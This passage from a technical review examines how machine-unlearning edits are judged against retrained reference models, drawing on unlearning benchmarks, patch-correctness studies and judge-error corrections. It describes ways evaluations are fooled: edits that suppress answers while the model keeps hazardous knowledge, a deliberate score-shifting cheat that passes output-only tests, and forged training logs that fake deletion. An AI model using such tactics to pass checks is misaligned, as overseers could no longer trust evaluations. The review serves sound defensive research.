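The reference met the first condition in 43 of the 45 cases, the second in 11 and the third in 7. It met all three in one case.

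The unedited model had studied the facts to keep and never had to forget anything, yet it met the second condition in only 4 cases, and its typical loss on those facts was 1.2 nats, so retraining had not gone wrong. The third condition was also too strict, because relearning makes any model drift. The unedited model drifted more than 0.5 nats from itself in 31 cases. Only 3 of the 820 edits passed. If Yang and Yeung had not checked the reference, they might have concluded that nearly every unlearning method fails, even though no model could be expected to pass.

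They also measured how much retrained references differ from one another. For one case in each family, they retrained the reference three times and compared the losses on each forgotten fact in new phrasings. In the middle family, nine in ten of the differences were at most 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. Across families, the lowest such figure was 0.82 nats and the highest, for the Qwen models, was 2.92 nats, a factor of almost 19 in probability. These estimates are rough because each is based on three retrainings and a handful of facts.

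Yang and Yeung then required an edit to come as close to the reference as separate retrainings in the same model family come to one another, while doing only limited damage to other knowledge. Under this new pass mark, 38 edits passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. But 29 of the 38 were edits to Qwen models, whose references varied most. When Yang and Yeung applied the strictest family's tolerance of 0.82 nats to all the models, only 4 edits passed. Allowing for the spread among retrainings stops a benchmark from failing good edits that differ from the reference no more than another retraining would, but a wide spread can also let bad edits pass.

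### Matching the reference on the wrong questions

Yang and Yeung found a more serious problem with the usual way of measuring closeness, which compares the edited model's outputs with the reference's on the phrasings used in training. Some edited models matched the reference well enough on those phrasings to count as adequate. On new phrasings, their loss on the forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which makes the facts about 17 times as likely. The edits had suppressed particular sentences but left much of the knowledge in place.

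Random differences between retrainings can't explain this result, because they would make the facts seem harder about as often as easier. Here the average lies clearly on one side, with a 95% interval from 2.48 to 3.16 nats. In the 15 cases where some edit passed the new mark, selecting by the usual measure would have given an edit 5.17 nats from the reference on new phrasings, while selecting by the new mark would have given one 0.80 nats away. That comparison favors the new mark, which selects for closeness on new phrasings.

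Tests with new phrasings can also miss knowledge that remains in the model. As a deliberate cheat, Yang and Yeung took the unedited model, which still had all the knowledge, and subtracted a fixed amount from its scores for the words in the answers it was supposed to forget. In 12 of the 45 cases, the penalty happened to put the model about as far from the facts as the reference, and it passed every test that used only outputs. They note that such a model would relearn the facts at once, so a recovery test should expose it.

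Judging an edit against a single retrained model can therefore produce both of the errors familiar from program repair. An edit can fail because it differs from one random retraining, or pass even though it matches that retraining only on the benchmark questions. Yang and Yeung used small models and artificial facts, so their exact numbers may not hold for large models.

### What retraining leaves behind

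The retrained reference also shows what an edited model should score on the forget set, and that score is sometimes high. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) edited models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. In their five main settings, the retrained models still answered 77% to 82% of the forget-set questions correctly, because they could work out many of the answers from what they had learned elsewhere. An edit that lowers accuracy to 30% therefore leaves the model far below the retrained reference.

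By one common measure, a membership test, the original models had even forgotten the forget-set questions better than the retrained models, which had never seen them. In this test, a classifier uses the model's confidence to try to tell forget-set questions from unseen ones. A score of 0 means the classifier does no better than guessing, which many researchers take as a sign of forgetting. In one setting, the original model scored 0.01 and the retrained model 0.19; in another, they scored 0.04 and 0.13. Both original models answered every forget-set question correctly, so the test probably failed to detect obvious memorisation. With only 100 forget-set questions, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

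Khan and colleagues then compared their 234 edited models with the originals. Of the 170 that kept at least 70% accuracy on the retain set, 132 were closer than the original to the retrained model's accuracy on the two sets, but 159 were further from the retrained model's activations. This agrees with the image classifiers that matched retraining in accuracy but differed from it internally. However, Khan and colleagues had only one retrained model per setting, so they could not measure how far apart the activations of two retrained models would be.

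A retrained reference is also less reliable when the forget and retain sets overlap. One of the benchmarks Khan and colleagues used, MMBench, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the options in another order. A random split would leave copies of about half the forget-set questions in the retain set, so a model retrained "without the data" would still have trained on much of it. Khan and colleagues removed the duplicates first.

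Related data can have the same effect without being identical. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, call the error that remains on a deleted record after retraining the deletion floor. If $\theta$ stands for the weights that retraining produces, the floor for a record with input $x$ and true answer $y$ is

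$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\text{loss}\left(f_\theta(x), y\right)\right],$$

the average over the randomness of retraining. The definition thus allows for many retrained models from the outset.

They measured the floor with artificial data in which some records belonged to families of near-copies. When they deleted a family's only member and retrained the model, the typical error on that record was 0.326 times the original model's ordinary test error. The ratio was 0.041 when one relative stayed in the data and 0.020 when 15 did. All the families grew at once, so the larger datasets may explain some of the drop, but isolated records had higher errors throughout. A model may therefore still predict a deleted record well even if it retains nothing from that record.

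Polat and colleagues also proved that matching retraining limits how badly an edited model can do on the deleted record. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the edit makes no outcome more than $k$ times as likely, or less than $1/k$ times as likely, as retraining would. Then the edited model's expected loss is at most $k$ times the retrained model's. If the retrained model's expected loss is 0.1, an edit that raises it to 0.5 requires $k$ to be at least 5, which is a very loose match. A developer therefore can't match retraining closely and also make the model fail on a record that the retrained model handles well.

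They tested this on real data about the energy of crystals. Gradient ascent raised the typical error on a deleted crystal to 3.1 times the floor and made predictions for other crystals 8% worse. The original model, with no edit, was already at 0.93 times the floor. These models predict a single number and are much simpler than language models, but the arithmetic of the limit does not depend on the type of model.

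### Why weights cannot prove deletion

Even if many retrained models count as correct, an auditor may not be able to verify unlearning from an edited model's weights. Thudi and colleagues argue that showing that training without the data could produce those weights would prove nothing, because training with the data could produce them too.

The argument relies on the fact that different batches of examples can change a model's weights in the same way. Each training step takes a small batch, calculates how each example would change the weights, and applies the average. In a model with one weight, a batch whose examples would change the weight by 2 and 4 changes it by 3, and so does a batch whose examples would change it by 1 and 5. If only the first batch contains the record to delete, the developer can replace it with the second in the training log. Every step in the log is still valid and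 the final weights are identical, so the developer can claim to have unlearned the record without changing the model.

Thudi and colleagues compare unlearning to returning a brick borrowed for a Lego castle. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, it seems fair for the builder to return the unused brick and leave the castle alone. But a builder who can paint bricks to look like anyone else's could claim that any brick in the castle came from someone else. They conclude that a developer can prove only that it followed a particular unlearning procedure, and that this requires an outside audit of the process.

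Later researchers doubt that developers could forge a log so easily. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) cites one study that found exact forging unrealistic with the limited-precision numbers computers use, and another that found forging difficult and detectable. But even honest retrainings differ, so an auditor has to allow some tolerance, and a forger only has to stay within it. These practical difficulties make forgery less likely, but the weights are still not proof of where they came from.

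### When the target is a capability

A privacy request identifies the data to remove, but a developer who wants a model to be useless to bioterrorists has to work out which data that is. Maini and colleagues describe finding the forget set as one of the two main challenges of real unlearning, and they think finding an exact retain set is just as hard. Papers, textbooks and forum posts may each contain part of the dangerous knowledge alongside ordinary biology. Each choice of what to remove gives a different retrained reference, and averaging over random seeds won't settle which choice is right.

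The closest equivalent to a retrained reference is a model trained from the start on filtered data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that such filtering gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. The paper also includes prompts for rewriting a dense scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam while keeping its technical content. The same knowledge can therefore appear in many forms, and a filter that removes the document but keeps the lecture does not produce a model without that knowledge.

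Even a perfect filter for dangerous documents might leave a dangerous model, because the model could work out the missing parts. Yang and Yeung measure how much the forget set contributes by the gap

$$G = \text{loss of the retrained model} - \text{loss of the original model},$$

with both losses taken on the facts to forget. In one experiment, they made the made-up facts easier and easier to deduce from the retained data, by linking names through chains of aliases. In general, the more the retained data imply a fact, the closer $G$ comes to zero. TOFU has some of this problem too. The retrained model's loss on the forget set was only about 0.5 to 2 nats, compared with about 8 on new questions, because its answers follow a predictable style.

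A gap of zero between the original and retrained models means the person's data made no difference, which is a good result for a privacy request. For a dangerous capability, it means the retrained model is about as dangerous as the original, so an edit that matched the retrained model perfectly would achieve nothing. Polat and colleagues likewise treat removing a record's influence and removing the behaviour it represents as separate goals.

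Zephyr's scores on the WMDP biology questions, 65.5% before CUT and 29.3% after, illustrate how much the two goals may differ. Suppose a version of Zephyr trained without any hazardous papers would score 50%, because ordinary biology is enough to answer many of the questions. The edited model would then be 20.7 percentage points from the retrained reference, and the unedited model would be 15.5 points from it. A benchmark that scored models by this distance would rank the unedited model higher, even though it still had all its hazardous knowledge.

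Using the retrained model only as an upper limit, as in Siddiqui and colleagues' recovery test, avoids that absurdity, because 29.3% is below the 50% limit. But a model that scores 49% would also pass, and it might still be a real help to an attacker. For a dangerous capability, the developer has to base the limit on what the model could help someone do, and retraining cannot show what that limit should be.

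## Scoring against a set of acceptable edits

A benchmark could avoid the problems of a single reference by accepting every edit that meets the goal, however little it resembles a known one. It would then need a test that separates good edits from bad ones, which is the fourth premise of the argument against reference edits. Program-repair researchers have measured how often such tests fail, and a few researchers have begun to do the same for unlearning.

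### Developers and generated tests

Repair researchers commonly label a plausible patch in one of two ways. They judge for themselves whether it is equivalent to the developer's patch, or they use software to generate extra tests from the developer's fixed program and reject any patch that gives different results. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018) compared both kinds of label with the judgments of 35 outside professional developers. The study used 189 patches that eight repair tools had generated for Java programs. Five developers per patch compared it with the original fix and said whether the two were equivalent.

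All five agreed on 118 patches. A majority agreed on 187, calling 35 correct and 152 wrong, and Le and colleagues used the majority view as the standard. The table shows how the repair tools' authors and two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, did against it:

| Source of the label | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Wrong patches accepted (of 152) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of repair tools | 2 | 10 |
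| DiffTGen | 0 | 125 |
| Randoop | 0 | 121 |
| Both generators together | 0 | 101 |

The authors also left nine of the wrong patches undecided. They misjudged roughly 6% of the correct patches and about the same share of the wrong ones. But because wrong patches were much more common, 10 of the 43 patches they called correct were wrong.

The generated tests never rejected a patch that the majority had called correct, but even together they missed two-thirds of the wrong ones. The majority had called only 35 patches correct, so the true rate of rejecting such patches could still be as high as 8%. The developers and the generators both used the original fix as their standard, so both would probably count a patch as wrong if it solved the problem in a way that changed the program's behaviour.

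People also make careless mistakes. Le and colleagues wrote to 11 developers who had disagreed with a majority and asked them to look again, without telling them they had been outvoted. Eight replied, and five changed their answer to the majority's.

Test generation has improved since then. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) used about 4.5 million generated tests on 638 patches from 14 tools and reports performance 190% higher than DiffTGen's. It also found errors in hand-assigned labels.

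### When patched programs behave differently

More recently, researchers have tested directly for differences between two patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches by three AI tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues also ran the projects' other tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

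They then built PatchDiff, which gives a language model both the repair tool's patch and the developer's, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It found such a test for 260 of the patches, or 29.6%. In a smaller comparison of 133 patches, PatchDiff found such tests for 56 and two general-purpose test generators found none, so aiming tests at the changed code evidently helps.

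A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With a certain setting off, SymPy wrongly rejected an ordinary point for having imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates. The tool's patch skipped that check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy would also accept a point that did have an imaginary coordinate, and PatchDiff's test tried to create such a point.

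One undecided patch was for Matplotlib, a charting library. The tool's patch and the developers' patch both fixed a bug that prevented users from saving certain charts to a file. But when a saved chart was loaded again, its `canvas` attribute was empty with the tool's patch and available with the developers'. It is unclear from the bug report whether anyone needs this attribute.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the tools' success rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in their abstract). This estimate counts all the undecided patches as correct, and if they were all wrong, the share would be about 31%. More tests would not narrow this range much, because the uncertainty comes from bug reports that leave the goal unclear.

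Rejecting every patch that behaved differently from the reference would lower the success rates by 17 points on average. It would also shrink the lead of the tool LearnByInteract over OpenHands from 7.2 points to 2.2. So even for ordinary code, the fourth premise holds only where someone has said clearly enough what the program should do.

### Metrics tried on models with a known history

With a trained model, researchers can at least test whether a metric detects knowledge they know is there. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) trained 30 small language models on text that included the facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, and another 30 on text without those facts. Models in the first group learned the facts from questions and answers, paraphrases or biographies. Some in the second group were trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on biographies of celebrities,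 so a metric could not succeed just by detecting the format.

Dorna and colleagues call a metric faithful if it gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that don't. They measure faithfulness as the probability that a random model with the knowledge outscores a random model without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

They then tested each metric's robustness on roughly 400 edited models, leaving out any that had lost more than 20% of their usefulness or that the metric did not count as having forgotten. In one test, they stored the weights at a precision of only 4 bits, which can bring back suppressed answers. In the other, they trained the edited models and retrained ones briefly on the forget set and compared how fast the scores rose. If a retrained model's score rises by 0.2 and an edited model's by 0.4, the metric gets 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, for that edit. Some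 of the results were:

| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Robustness to 4-bit storage | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of an answer the model needs before it can finish it | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | Preference for the right answer over a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
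| ROUGE | Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Min-K | Signs that the model trained on the text | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength did best overall. The truth ratio was the most faithful, but many models that had forgotten the facts by that measure relearned them much faster than a retrained model did. A researcher who chose a metric by faithfulness alone would have missed this problem.

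The faithfulness test is fairly easy because its models either learned the facts and give them when asked, or never learned them. It leaves out the hardest models to judge, which learned the facts but no longer give them when asked. The robustness tests use edited models, but nobody knows how much knowledge each one still holds. A low score there may mean that the edit suppressed knowledge in a way that no metric based on ordinary answers could detect.

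The best metric also depends on the setting. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extends the comparison on TOFU to 20 metrics, including some that measure the model's internals. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same kind of test to 13 metrics for models that handle images and text. BLEU, a word-overlap score, was the best overall in that test, and a metric related to ROUGE came second, although ROUGE had done worse than most of the metrics in the original comparison. Benchmark designers therefore need to validate their metrics on their own task.

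### A test that needs no retrained model

Retraining is what makes these checks expensive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, published a test in March that avoids it. They reasoned that when a network trains on a group of images, the whole group leaves a common trace in the weights, so the network's activations on different images from the group should be related. The test has four steps:

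1. Split the images that the network should have forgotten into two random halves, and record the network's activations on each.
2. Measure the dependence between the halves as $\text{Tr}(KHLH)/(n-1)^2$, where $n$ is the number of images in each half, $K$ and $L$ hold the similarities between images within each half, and $H$ subtracts the averages. Repeat this with the second half in 200 random orders.
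3. Do the same for images known to have been in the training data and for images known not to have been.
4. Count the group as forgotten if its results are closer to those for the images that were never in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a classifier of small photographs that had to forget 10% of its training images. They drew 100 groups of 1,000 images from the forget set and counted how many groups the test considered forgotten:

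| Network | Accuracy on the forget set | Success of a membership attack | Groups counted as forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 54% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4% |

Unroll does as well as retraining on the membership test, but the new test counts almost none of its groups as forgotten. An edit that trained the network on random labels for the forget set does much better on the new test, yet the edited network still classifies 98.6% of those images correctly, compared with 93.3% for the retrained network. Either the new test or the accuracy comparison is misleading about this edit, and the study doesn't show which.

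The test also makes mistakes on networks whose history is known. It counted 6% of the retrained network's groups as still remembered, or 13% when it used the network's outputs instead of its last internal layer. With groups of only 400 images, it did little better than guessing on some smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues add that it may count general damage to a network as unlearning.

The paper's mathematical argument doesn't explain why the test works. It drops several terms because the images in the two halves are drawn independently, but the same reasoning would also remove the term it keeps. The difference may come instead from how tightly a network groups images it has trained on, in which case an edit that only loosened the grouping might pass. The evidence for the test is therefore experimental, and covers image classifiers and image generators but no language models.

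### Correcting a score for known errors

All these tests make mistakes, but a benchmark can allow for mistakes whose rates it knows. Suppose that researchers make 100 edits, of which 30 are acceptable, and score them in two ways:

| Test | Good edits accepted (of 30) | Bad edits accepted (of 70) | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with one reference | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Looser test | 28 | 12 | 40% |

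The first figure is too low and the second too high. Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect medical tests, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models that grade answers:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Here $p$ is the apparent success rate, $q_1$ is the share of good edits that the test accepts, and $q_0$ is the share of bad edits that it rejects. For the looser test, $q_1 = 28/30$ and $q_0 = 58/70$, so

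$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{0.400 + 0.829 - 1}{0.829 + 0.933 - 1} = \frac{0.229}{0.762} = 0.30.$$

The strict test has $q_1 = 10/30$ and $q_0 = 1$, so its corrected rate is 0.10/0.333, also 30%. Either test can give the right total if its error rates are known. But the correction can't show which edits are good, and 12 of the 40 edits that the looser test accepts are still bad.

Researchers have to estimate the error rates from other edits whose quality they know. If they used 50 good edits and 50 bad ones, the 95% interval around the 30% would run from about 14% to 46%. In an example with a somewhat less accurate judge, Lee, Zeng and colleagues needed about 200 cases to get an interval less than 10 points wide. The formula can give a negative rate when the share of edits a test accepts is smaller than the share of bad edits it usually accepts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*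 (2026), which uses the correction to count similar comments by different reviewers of scientific papers, reports zero in such cases.

The problem is more serious if error rates differ between unlearning methods. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying one set of error rates to several models can make the worse one look better. Suppose a second method produces only 25 good edits in 100, but its bad edits suppress knowledge so well that the looser test accepts 30% of them instead of 17%. The test would accept about 46 of the 100 edits, and correcting that figure with the old error rates would give 38%. The second method would then rank ahead of the first, although it produced fewer good edits. Methods that hide knowledge well would benefit most from this mistake.

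### Testing the test

Benchmark designers should therefore run their test on models of known quality before using it to judge edits. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, did this with a membership test that compares deleted records with unseen ones. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and they accepted scores from 0.45 to 0.55. Models retrained without the deleted records passed on a collection of scientific papers. On a collection of books, one such model scored 0.257 and another 0.122, so the test would have failed models that met the standard exactly.

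The likely cause was an unsuitable comparison. The "unseen" books, chosen because the original language model had probably not been trained on them, came from a different pool than the deleted books. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with books from the same pool as the deleted ones, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

Known bad models matter just as much, and should include the unedited model, one with general damage, and one built to hide the knowledge, because each can expose a different weakness. Gulati and Wunder found that the membership test alone accepted badly damaged models, so they also required an edit to raise the loss on the deleted records by at least half as much as retraining did, to move the loss on retained records by no more than a fifth of that amount, and to raise the loss on retained and other text by at most about 0.1 nats. No version of the three methods they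 tested on the scientific papers met all the conditions.

Tolerances should be based on repeated retraining, because otherwise even the retrained reference may fail, as it did under Yang and Yeung's first pass mark. Gulati and Wunder also repeated the original training with another random seed and gave models a routine update that deleted nothing, to see how far the loss moves without unlearning.

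A benchmark that accepts several results also needs a chance baseline, because extra references raised the expected score of random diagnoses. For model edits, researchers could make random changes to the weights, each the same size as the edit being tested, and count how many pass.

Publishing the strict and loose scores together would show how much the result depends on the choice of test. In the example, the true score of 30% lies between the strict score of 10% and the loose score of 40%. The true score will lie between the two whenever the strict test accepts no bad edits and the loose test accepts at least as many bad edits as it rejects good ones.

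Researchers should also check whether the ranking of methods changes. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight unlearning methods by a combination of forgetting, privacy and usefulness, where privacy meant resembling a retrained model in membership tests. GradDiff, a version of gradient ascent, came last with 0.009. When they left out privacy, it came first with 0.87. The retrained model's scores for forgetting and usefulness, 0.31 and 0.99, combine to 0.47 by the same formula, so six of the eight methods would beat it. The second ranking rewards a model for doing worse on the forgotten questions than if it had never learned the answers. That is a fault if the goal is privacy, but it may be acceptable if the goal is to remove a dangerous capability.

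### The cost of each mistake

The right test also depends on which mistake does more harm. In the example, the strict test rejects 20 good edits, while the looser one rejects 2 good edits and accepts 12 bad ones. Let $c_R$ be the cost of rejecting a good edit and $c_A$ the cost of accepting a bad one. The looser test is cheaper only if

$$2c_R + 12c_A < 20c_R, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c_A < 1.5\,c_R.$$

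That may well be true for a harmless fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Accepting a bad edit leaves a wrong answer that someone can correct later, while rejecting a good one wastes a researcher's work.

For knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, $c_A$ is far larger. A developer who wrongly rejects an edit can try another, which takes more computing time and delays the release. But after wrongly accepting one, the developer may publish the weights or relax other safeguards, and nobody can recall weights that others have copied. Attackers also need only one way to recover the knowledge, and they can keep looking after the evaluation ends.

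Bad edits also make up more of the accepted ones when good edits are rare. Gulati and Wunder make a similar point about detecting rare deleted records, and the same arithmetic applies here. If only 5% of edits are good, the share of accepted edits that are good is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.933}{0.05 \times 0.933 + 0.95 \times 0.171} \approx 0.22,$$

so almost four in five of the edits that the looser test accepts would be bad. That test might still be useful for choosing which edits to examine further, but it would be a poor basis for releasing a model.

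Scoring can also be too strict. If hardly any edit can pass, developers can't use the benchmark to see which methods are improving, so they have little reason to run it. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had to audit the problems to find out whether the models or the benchmark were responsible. An impossible standard for forgetting could also push developers towards stronger edits that remove useful knowledge of biology along with the dangerous knowledge. Or they might give up on unlearning and release the model unedited, which would be worse than combining an imperfect edit with other safeguards.

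A strict test of resemblance to the reference also offers little protection against a dangerous model, because an edit can pass it and still fail a recovery test. For dangerous capabilities, developers would do better to use stricter recovery and extraction tests, and to accept any edit that passes them and leaves the model useful.
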